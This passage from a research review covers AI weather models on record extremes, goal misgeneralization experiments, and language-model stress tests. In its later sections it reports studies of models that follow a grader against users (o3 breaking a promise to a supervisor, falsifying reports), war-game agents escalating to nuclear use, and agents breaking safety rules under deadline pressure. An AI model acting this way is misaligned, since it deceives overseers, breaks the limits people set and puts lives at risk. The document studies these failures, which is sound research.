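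Judging only extreme outcomes also rewards exaggeration, since a forecaster who predicted a record every day would never be penalized for false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. To address this, Zhang and colleagues added two checks. One counted false alarms as well as misses, and the other used only cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES performed better in both.

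The critics' argument is incomplete because selecting record days also makes a single simulation look bad. If HRES picked one of the possible futures at random, it would show 38 °C on 80% of the days that reached 43 °C, and its mean squared error on those days would be 20, compared with 16 for the average forecast. Averaging explains why AI models forecast too few records, but something else must explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records that occurred.

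For temperature, much of the answer seems to be the choice of reference data. Zhang and colleagues followed common practice in their main test by checking the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis, the estimate of current conditions from which each HRES forecast starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues checked every model against both. These are typical errors two days ahead, on the records that ERA5 contained in 2020:

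| | Checked against ERA5 | Checked against the HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C |
| Heat, GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C |
| Wind, HRES | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| Wind, GraphCast | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

Which model forecasts record heat best depends on the reference data used to score the forecasts, but HRES is better on record wind with either reference. Its advantage on wind is therefore harder to attribute to the choice of reference.

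### Scoring the whole range of outcomes

A fairer test asks each system for probabilities. Weather services run an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in how the model runs. If 10 of 50 members exceed the record, the forecast probability $p$ is 20%. The Brier score then compares $p$ with the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it doesn't:

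$$(p - o)^2.$$

Lower is better. If the true chance is 20%, an honest forecaster averages $0.2 \times 0.8^2 + 0.8 \times 0.2^2 = 0.16$. Always saying 0% averages 0.20, and always saying 100% averages 0.80. Scores that honest probabilities minimise are called proper. To judge severity as well, researchers add up the Brier penalties for every temperature $z$ above the record $u$:

$$\int_u^\infty \big(P(\text{forecast} > z) - \mathbf{1}\{\text{outcome} > z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

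The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This *tail score* includes every day, even those when no record was broken, so it penalises both misses and false alarms.

Wessel and colleagues applied such scores to forecasts of heat over land in 2022, made 12 hours to five days ahead. They compared the European Centre's physics-based ensemble with two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind, GenCast and WeatherNext 2. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of the heat records that occurred were above every member of the physics-based ensemble, and 9–17% were above every member of WeatherNext 2. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded every member of the physics-based ensemble, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier.

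A simple statistical correction closes part of that gap. The physics-based ensemble's range of forecasts was too narrow, and after a correction fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, it missed only 9–16% of records. The AI advantage on the Brier score shrank but remained. For records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, and the corrected ensemble scored 14% better.

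These results use the HRES analysis as the reference. Against ERA5, the ranking was inconsistent, and the physics-based ensemble sometimes won. The two references often differ on which records were broken. One contained 795,818 heat records in 2022 and the other 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles again did better, but 50–52% of station records still exceeded the forecasts of all their members, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

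Van Velthoven and colleagues tested whether the advantage lasts further beyond the record, using four AI ensembles' forecasts for 2022, made two to ten days ahead. They measured how far the weather exceeded each record in standard deviations of that month's local extremes from year to year. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles improved the tail score for heat by 18–34% at the old record and by 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond it, whereas a cap would suggest a smaller improvement further beyond the record.

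However, the heat result is weaker than it looks. Only 28 cases in the year went that far beyond the record, and some may belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble overestimated the probability of such extreme heat by a factor of about eight, and most of the AI ensembles' improvement came from raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases, three of the four AI ensembles had worse tail scores than the physics-based one. The records were also defined using ERA5, which may have favoured models that learned its climate.

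Record-breaking cold is better evidence of extrapolation. Across 203 cases at the same distance beyond the record, all four AI ensembles did better than the physics-based ensemble two days ahead. WeatherNext 2's average tail score was about half that of the physics-based ensemble (lower is better).

For wind forecasts two days ahead, with the threshold set at the old record, three of the AI ensembles had tail scores 16–19% better than the physics-based ensemble's, while the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. For forecasts ten days ahead, with the threshold two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and one other AI ensemble were about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble, and only one AI ensemble was still better.

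### Removing the strongest storms from training

A local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in a model's training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when it doesn't. They removed every sample in which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals from the training data of an AI model called FourCastNet. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For a control version, they removed the same number of ordinary samples. They trained each version five times from different random starting weights and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms.

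The full version and the control usually forecast the drop in pressure fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms barely got below 980 hectopascals, whereas Category 5 in these data means less than 970. If a storm's pressure had already fallen below 988 hectopascals when the forecast began, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. Averaging can't explain the difference, because the versions differed only in their training data.

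The usual checks would not have revealed the problem, because the version trained without strong storms matched the others on everyday global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. It forecast Hurricane Lee in 2023 as a moderate storm, with no sign in the forecasts that anything was wrong.

Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the model on data that left out strong cyclones in only one ocean basin. These versions were much better at forecasting strong cyclones in that basin, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hectopascals, so the model had applied something it learned from storms in other oceans. Winter storms outside the tropics can have equally low pressure, but they get their energy in a different way and did not help. Without examples of strong cyclones from any basin, the model couldn't forecast them from what it had learned about weak ones.

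A later experiment with rainfall had a more hopeful result. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, trained a model on storms in southeast Texas after withholding the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. The model then generated 32 possible continuations of each withheld storm from its first hours. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak intensity.

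This shows that a model can produce events beyond its training range, but not that it can forecast them. Tsao and colleagues instructed the model to generate an extreme storm, whereas a forecaster has to find out whether a storm will become extreme. The model is meant for planners who want to test flood defences, which doesn't require predicting which storm is coming.

Forecasting probabilities hasn't solved the problem of predicting storm strength either. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the paths of about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025 better than the physics-based ensemble. But it tended to underestimate their peak winds, which the ensemble predicted more accurately. Rarity may not be the only cause, because the ERA5 training data also understates cyclone strength, and FGN may still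 reproduce that error after further training on better data.

Adding the missing storms to the training data is a more direct remedy. According to Smart Cities Dive (2026), the researchers who ran the FourCastNet experiment later found that as few as five extreme events simulated with a physics-based model can substantially improve an AI model's predictions of such events.

### Why weather may be a favourable case

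The October 2026 results contradict the strong claim that AI models cannot forecast beyond the local record, at least for temperature. The FourCastNet experiment still supports the narrower claim that they fail on kinds of events absent from their training data for every region. Zhang and colleagues themselves mention a case consistent with both findings, in which GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, perhaps because similar weather had occurred in other regions. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed comparisons and judged AI models better on temperature extremes and cyclone paths. It still judged physics-based models better on records, but its formal review excluded preprints.

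Weather models have more data to learn from than other AI systems. ERA5 for 1979 to 2017, sampled every six hours, contains about 57,000 snapshots of the whole planet, each with around a million grid cells. The same physical laws apply in all of them, on mild days and in heatwaves, so a model can learn about heatwaves in one country from heatwaves in another. A robotaxi company has no comparable archive of city-wide power cuts, and drivers and pedestrians may behave differently when the power is out.

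AI weather models also depend on physics. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that physics-based models help to supply their training data and usually the starting conditions for each forecast. Physics-based models can also simulate extremes that have never happened. Nobody has equally good equations for a crowd at a dark junction or a hospital that has lost its laboratory computers.

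Forecasters can also compare an AI forecast with a physics-based one, and they often have days to do it. Zhang and colleagues recommend running both kinds of model in parallel. A second AI model would be a weaker check, because the three they tested tended to make errors on the same records. Someone watching the forecasts for Hurricane Lee could have noticed that the physics-based model disagreed. By contrast, a remote worker with a few seconds to answer a robotaxi's request has no second forecast to consult.

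## Experiments on what trained agents pursue in unfamiliar settings

Researchers can test for wrong goals only in systems that take actions, which weather models do not. They therefore train agents in small artificial worlds, where the researchers know exactly what earns a reward.

### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a video-game level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that earns points. During training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved it to random places afterwards, the agent still handled the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

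Software generated varied training levels, which taught the agent to cope with layouts it had never met but not to pursue the coin, because the coin was always in the same place. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent missed the coin far less often, and higher percentages reduced the misses further.

Langosco and colleagues tested the guess that their agent had learned to "run to the right." One part of the agent chose actions, and another estimated how many points were still to come. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right, although the estimates were highest just before the wall. The two parts had learned different proxy goals,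 so examining one would have led to a wrong prediction about the other.

Sometimes the training reward doesn't determine which goal is right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and when they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. In their version of the keys-and-chests world, an agent trained where keys were scarce kept collecting keys it didn't need.

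They also tested their formal definition of goal misgeneralization in a small grid world, where they could list every possible goal because each was a single square. The calculation gave a probability of over 99.9% that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and 7% for an agent that got stuck. The definition therefore works when the list of possible goals is complete, but a list of goals for a robotaxi would be incomplete.

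### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers usually train commercial models in several stages, and retraining a faulty system adds another. Brown and Young examined what happens to a goal learned in an earlier stage. Their agents moved around 8-by-8 mazes, each containing an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent gained a point for reaching the object and lost a tenth of a point for every other move.

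Twelve agents were each trained to pursue one object. Copies of each agent were then trained on eight different second objects, one per copy, which added 96 agents for a total of 108 in the main analysis. Every agent was tested in mazes containing two objects to see which it reached first. The tests used 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had pursued in training, and each agent faced every pair 100 times.

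Nothing in training required consistent choices between such objects, but the agents mostly made them. Brown and Young gave each object a score $V$ for each agent, much like a chess rating, so that the chance of choosing object $A$ over object $B$ was

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted its more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure covers a larger set of about 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. The agents therefore had consistent preferences in unfamiliar mazes, and these generally depended more on shape than on colour.

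Agents kept the goals they learned in the first stage of training after going through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and the two-stage agents generally showed the same pattern. When the two objects shared a feature, agents also learned less about the new feature in the second stage. An agent that had learned to pursue another red shape before training on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

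### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young explain these results with a method they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how each stage of training would change them. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on an object raises its value towards a fixed target, and the more noticeable feature gets more of the increase.

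In a simplified version, both features are equally noticeable and don't affect each other. If the object's current value is $v$ and the target is $T$, each of its two features changes by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(T - v).$$

Suppose the target is 2 and every feature starts at 0. Training on a blue diamond raises blue and diamond to 1 each. Training on a red cross then raises red and cross to 1 each without lowering blue or diamond, so the agent values the two objects equally.

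Retraining can do worse than that when the objects share a feature. If the agent is instead trained first on a red diamond, red and diamond are each worth 1. A red cross is then already worth 1, so the second stage adds only 1 more, raising red to 1.5 and cross to 0.5. The red cross reaches its target of 2, but the red diamond is now worth 2.5. The agent would score well in the retraining mazes and still go for the diamond whenever both were available. Putting Brown and Young's fitted values into their full formula gives the same ranking, with about 1.9 for the red diamond and 1.4 for the red cross.

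The formula also suggests including the old object in the retraining mazes, with no reward for reaching it. Each adjustment then increases the weight on the new object's distinctive features and decreases the weight on the old object's. Without such distinguishing cases, retraining can backfire. For example, more practice at junctions with a green light could strengthen a taxi's goal of waiting for green.

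The fitted method predicted an agent's preferred object from its training history alone 79% or 88% of the time, depending on whether the calculation included runs in which the agent reached neither object. A version that considered only the last training stage was right 72% or 77% of the time. Ignoring the order of the stages lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, although order had a clear effect when the two objects shared a feature. These percentages come from the agents used to fit the method, but its error was only slightly larger on agents left out of the fitting.

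Brown and Young used one kind of network and one training algorithm, and trained each agent only once. In the main analysis, the second-stage mazes contained only the new object, so an agent lost nothing by keeping its old preference. The experiment therefore shows that old goals persist when retraining never penalizes them, but it doesn't measure how quickly they fade under retraining that does.

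### Retraining that selects a behaviour

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built language models that would fail in a controlled way when someone retrained them. In the simplest case:

1. They took a set of multiple-choice questions and made two copies of each, one labelled "Distribution: A" and the other "Distribution: B".
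2. They wrote answers for two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. Each answer begins with the character's name.
3. They trained a model with 1 billion weights to imitate both, until it answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.
4. They applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A only, with a reward for correct answers and none for using either name.

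Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on questions labelled A, but fell from 0.40 to 0 on the same questions labelled B. The model could still produce the answers, as it did when the questions were labelled A, but it now almost always answered as Alice, who refuses questions labelled B. Training on B instead had the opposite effect.

Barzdukas and colleagues call this *policy selection*: training changes which of several existing behaviours the model expresses and leaves the behaviours themselves alone. In their simplified mathematical version, behaviour $i$ supplies a share $w_i$ of the answers and earns an average reward $r_i$. The share is proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$, and training changes $\eta_i$ at the rate

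$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward over all answers. If Alice and Bob each supply half the answers and earn 0.6 and 0 on questions labelled A, the average is 0.3. Alice's $\eta$ then rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. How either character treats questions labelled B doesn't enter the formula, because none of those questions are in the retraining data.

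They proved that the share of any behaviour that earns less than the best reward shrinks towards zero, and that if two behaviours tie for the best reward, the initial lead of the more common one grows.

The head start may explain the result of another test, which imitated a developer who regularly retrains a model on recent work. The labels were now years, from 2024 to 2027, and the model mixed three behaviours, which were to answer questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse later ones. At first it mostly showed the 2024 behaviour. Retraining on 2025 questions made the 2025 behaviour dominant, at 81% of answers, and left the model performing poorly on 2026 questions. Retraining on 2026 questions then fixed that, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout.

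The 2025 training round could also have corrected the model's behaviour on 2026 questions, because the behaviour that answered questions up to 2026 received the same reward on 2025 questions. But the researchers had included that behaviour in only 5% of the original examples, compared with 15% for the 2025 behaviour. The zero for 2027 is less informative, because none of the three behaviours answered 2027 questions, so training had no better behaviour to select.

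The two-character result also held for models with up to 27 billion parameters, and when the two labels were replaced by two different sets of questions, one of them testing reading comprehension. In a larger version with twenty behaviours and six labels, training on three of the labels raised accuracy on those three to roughly 60% and lowered it to zero on the other three.

These models were deliberately built to fail. Barzdukas and colleagues describe theirs as existence proofs and don't expect natural failures to look much like them. They varied the model, the labels and the signs of each behaviour separately, but found it hard to vary them all together. The experiments show that a model's score can rise during retraining while its performance collapses elsewhere, but not how often this happens in models that weren't built to do it.

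### Following the grader

The evidence about o3 comes from a company's own training run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a late version of the model was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model returned 4.

Such examples are suggestive, but a model may treat a note about a grader as a trap. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs before the test by training it on invented articles, memos and textbooks that described what OpenAI's grader rewarded and what the company's leaders wanted. The documents never showed a model acting on this information, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

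One set of beliefs isn't enough, because a helpful model might infer that if the grader rewards something, users want it too. The researchers trained two copies with opposite beliefs. In one, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and the leaders wanted honesty. In the other, the two preferences were reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in behaviour between the copies:

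$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader: finish, leaders: honesty}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader: honesty, leaders: finish}).$$

In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete a coding task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports how often it then broke the promise:

| | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
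|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern. So did tests of harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, company leaders and an invented European law. Its choices changed comparatively little when those three conflicted with each other. The shift towards the grader was clear in two of the four main coding tests and mixed in the other two.

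The researchers checked the method on two models that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding preference, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The measure therefore responds to a known difference in training, though less strongly in one model than in the other.

The o3 result covers one run, mostly short programming tasks, and versions without safety training, so it doesn't show how often the released product behaves this way. It is still closer to deployment than a maze is. The paper also cites the newer Claude Fable 5, whose unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training.

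A model of this kind would look easy to correct, but retraining could leave its goal of pleasing the grader unchanged. The late version broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed that honesty earned the reward, so a developer who began rewarding honesty might see a large improvement. Højmark and colleagues warn that such retraining may only teach the model a new fact about the grader.

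OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an early training method for reducing hidden misalignment, where a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that this training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. This result is preliminary support for the worry and a reason to test a retrained model under changed beliefs as well as on new tasks.

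### Asking for help

If retraining is slow or unreliable, an agent could keep its faulty goal and ask someone else what to do in unfamiliar situations. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun with an agent that had trained with the coin always at the right. Whenever the agent asked for help, a second agent, trained with the coin in random places, chose its next action.

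The researchers first had the agent ask when it was unsure what to do, for instance when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. They tried five measures of uncertainty, and all of them improved the results, even when the agent asked rarely. But the agent asked most often at the far right wall, after it had run past the coin, and seldom at the coin itself. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than using any of the five measures, probably because some of the random requests came early enough to matter.

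The delay occurs because the agent's goal is to run to the right, so a coin in the middle of the level doesn't make it any less certain of its next action. It becomes uncertain only when it reaches the wall and the level doesn't end. In a taxi that has learned to wait for green, the same rule might never trigger a request at a junction where the traffic lights are out, because the taxi would be certain that waiting was correct.

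Trinh and colleagues next tried a detector of unfamiliar inputs. It barely improved on the uncertainty measures when applied to the raw images, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did about as well as asking at random when applied to the agent's internal activity, and its requests had no apparent connection to the coin.

Much better timing was possible. To estimate a theoretical upper limit, the researchers trained a separate rule for when to ask, directly on the test levels. With access to the images, the rule asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A rule with access only to the agent's internal activity asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often happened to be.

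Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's network doesn't represent the coin, which fits the earlier finding that a visible coin made no difference to the estimated score. But the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained picked up the coin somewhat more often than agents unable to see it would have, so the network may represent it slightly. Even if it does, a detector can't flag something that the network has nearly filtered out.

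The difficulty extends beyond one game. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert, across 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and all did substantially worse than handing over control at the best possible times.

Language models have far more knowledge of the world than a CoinRun agent, but they also ask for help at the wrong times. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), leading models completed 75–89% of tasks when they had all the information they needed, but only 4–24% when some was missing and they had to decide whether to ask for it. Reinforcement learning made a model with 32 billion parameters better at asking for help and at completing tasks, and the gains carried over to other kinds of task. This suggests that developers can train models before a crisis to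 ask for help when they need it.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) compares the cost of a wrong decision, $c_w$, with the cost of a person's time, $c_\ell$. If $p$ is the chance that the model's decision is wrong, handing it over is worthwhile when

$$p\,c_w > c_\ell.$$

If the penalty is 100 for a mistake and 2 for a request, the model should ask whenever $p$, the probability of a mistake, is above 2%. In the study, models differed widely in when they asked, and neither size nor architecture accounted for the difference. Overconfident models act when they should defer. A model with the wrong goal may also estimate $p$ accurately by its own standard but wrongly by the operator's.

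The CoinRun helper also had the advantage of replying before the game moved on, which no human operator can do. If a person needs several seconds to reply, the agent has to ask before it reaches the coin or wait there safely for the answer.

### From small worlds to a live emergency

In small worlds, researchers know the intended goal and can repeat a failure hundreds of times, which they can't do with a city-wide power cut. But small worlds may also make some problems look worse than they are in large models. A CoinRun agent starts from random weights and learns mostly what helps it score. A large language model first learns from a vast amount of text, so it probably represents many things that its later rewards don't depend on. But representing the intended goal doesn't make a model pursue it. In some of the o3 tests, the model acknowledged in its written reasoning what the company's leaders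 wanted, then did what the grader rewarded.

In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels made a large difference when the agent learned from those levels throughout training. Adding 2% of unusual cases to a finished system's training may not repair it. In Brown and Young's experiment, the old preferences were still there after a second stage of 3 million training steps, as many as in the first.

Suppose a robotaxi company finds during a power cut that its cars wait forever at junctions where the traffic lights are out. It could retrain the driving system on recordings from that evening. The computing might be quick, since Barzdukas and colleagues changed their small model's behaviour with 480 practice questions. But if all the recordings came from dark junctions, the new version could improve there and get worse at ordinary ones. Testing it on more dark junctions wouldn't reveal the decline.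 The company would also need recordings of ordinary driving, and tests on situations left out of the retraining, such as flooded roads.

The company doesn't have time for those checks while passengers are waiting. Releasing the new version without the checks would put an untested change into every car at once, in the conditions where mistakes are hardest to notice. During the emergency, remote workers would do better to override the waiting cars or bring them to a safe stop, and engineers could save the recordings for retraining afterwards.

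## Simulated emergencies and pressure tests of language models

Mazes and video games leave out much of what makes an emergency hard, such as incomplete reports, rules that no longer fit the situation and people begging for a quick answer. Researchers can include all of these in written scenarios for language models without endangering anyone. They have tested models as medical advisers, as leaders of nuclear-armed states and as agents completing tasks. The intended goal in these tests is usually less clear than in CoinRun, where only the coin earned points, so it is harder to tell a capability failure from a wrong goal.

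### Judging how urgent a case is

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested its *triage*, the sorting of patients by urgency, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and one that added findings such as blood test results. They then changed the patient's race, sex and circumstances to make 16 variants of each version, which gave 960 responses in all. Each time, the system had to choose one of four answers: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

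Three physicians decided the right answers beforehand, and in half the cases they allowed only one. On those cases, ChatGPT Health was least accurate at the two ends of the urgency scale. It was right 35% of the time for the mildest cases and 48% for emergencies, compared with 93% when the answer was "within weeks" and 77% when it was "within 24 to 48 hours". In 33 of the 64 emergency responses, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it leans towards the middle of the scale, possibly because its training data contain few extreme cases.

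Those 64 responses came from only four written cases, two of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The two asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. On textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reaction, the system made no such error in 128 responses. It seems to have recognised emergencies that fit a standard description and missed those where the danger lay in how the illness was developing.

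In one asthma response, ChatGPT Health called the patient's raised carbon dioxide an early sign of failing breathing, then dismissed it because it didn't prove immediate respiratory failure. This could be a capability failure or a wrong objective. Suppose the chance of an emergency is 10%, and missing one is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary hospital visit. If an unnecessary visit counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.1 × 50 = 5 for waiting and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for going to hospital. If a system advises waiting, we can't tell from that advice alone whether it underestimated the chance of an emergency, which is a capability failure, or gave too little weight to missing one, which is a wrong objective.

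An automatic safeguard also failed in a way unrelated to the danger. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, a banner with a crisis helpline appeared in all 16 responses when the case described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results.

### The same cases in another format

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic variant of the same 60 cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They changed how the patient's message read and how the model had to answer. These are the results for the four emergency cases:

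| Patient's message | Form of the answer | Emergency responses scored as not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

The answers that produced the 50% were mostly sensible, although the figure looks similar to the original result. When the ketoacidosis case gave no test results, for example, models told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. Two of the six models also served as judges, converting each free-text answer to a letter, and they often gave this advice the letter for "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free-text answers depended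 on something the patient still had to check or report.

Multiple-choice formats can also cause errors. In an earlier experiment with a similar asthma case, three of five models each chose the letter for emergency care in at most 6 of 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when they could answer freely.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that much of the headline error rate comes from how it was measured. This is a convincing criticism of the 52% figure, especially since the physician who reviewed a sample of answers disagreed with the emergency label for asthma. But the retest didn't include ChatGPT Health, and each format produced new answers, so some of the advice may have changed along with the scoring. Advice that starts with a home test also uses up some of the patient's limited time.

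Newer models give advice that is not urgent enough less often, but they still do so more in serious cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 8% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. In the remaining cases, the rates were 3%, 6% and 9%. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because a model cannot underestimate the urgency of a case at the lowest urgency level.

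### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of military decisions by five language models. In each game, one model ran eight imaginary nations for 14 turns, choosing each nation's moves from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly. When the game began without a conflict, about 0.2% of the actions chosen by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were nuclear, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 chose no nuclear actions.

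A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm chose nuclear actions 7% of the time. It once justified a strike with "We have it! Let's use it." This is weak evidence that the model had a goal, since a model without that training mainly continues text in a plausible way.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both models announced what they intended to do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announcement. The possible actions were ranked from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

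In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Losing models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two resulted from a rule that occasionally made an action more escalatory than the model had chosen, to simulate an accident.

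Twelve games had a deadline and nine were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in the games with a deadline. On a scale that ends at 1,000, its median peak was 175 (nuclear posturing) in open-ended games and 900 (beyond an explicit threat of strategic attack) in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time without a deadline and every time with one. Claude's median peak was about 850 in both groups.

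In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on the last turn. Its opponent, Gemini, had just used that record to predict a conventional attack. A human supervisor watching the first 18 turns might have made the same mistake.

The deadline may not explain all of the change, because Payne built deadlines into particular scenarios, some of which also involved fear of a first strike or the survival of the regime. The deadlines counted turns rather than seconds, so the models had no less time to think. A deadline made defeat final and left the opponent no later turn in which to retaliate, and a skilled player would take both into account.

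The rules also rewarded escalation, since the side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Payne assumed that each leader's aim was the security of the state, but the simulation didn't specify this. A model that escalated may therefore have been playing well by the rules, and we can't tell from the games whether it would pursue the same goal in a real crisis. The games do show that a model's restraint under one set of conditions is a poor guide to its behaviour under another.

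Small changes in presentation also affect how models respond. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier research in which models' decisions changed when a crisis scenario was reworded or run again. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

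### Safety rules that block the task

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, gave agents everyday jobs, such as planning a trip, and safety rules that got in the way. In one example, a traveller has to reach Tokyo by 9 a.m., but a strict rule forbids flying. The agent searches for trains and finds that the fastest arrives five hours late. After several more attempts, it books a flight "as an exception".

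One study compared five models under low and high pressure. Reaching the goal counted as a success even if the agent broke rules. If a task could not be completed within the rules, a well-explained refusal counted as a success.

| | Rule checks passed, low → high pressure | Tasks successful, low → high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43% → 32% | 13% → 9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% → 33% | 12% → 12% |
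| Llama-3-70B | 43% → 40% | 48% → 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% → 47% | 66% → 59% |
| GPT-4o | 71% → 55% | 61% → 69% |

Jiang and Tang argue that capable agents knowingly trade safety for success. GPT-4o's results fit this, since it broke more rules and completed more tasks under higher pressure. Gemini's results fit less well, because it broke more rules but completed fewer tasks. Even under low pressure, GPT-4o failed 29% of the rule checks, so some of its violations may be plain mistakes. Jiang and Tang attribute the smallest model's failures mainly to forgetting the rules.

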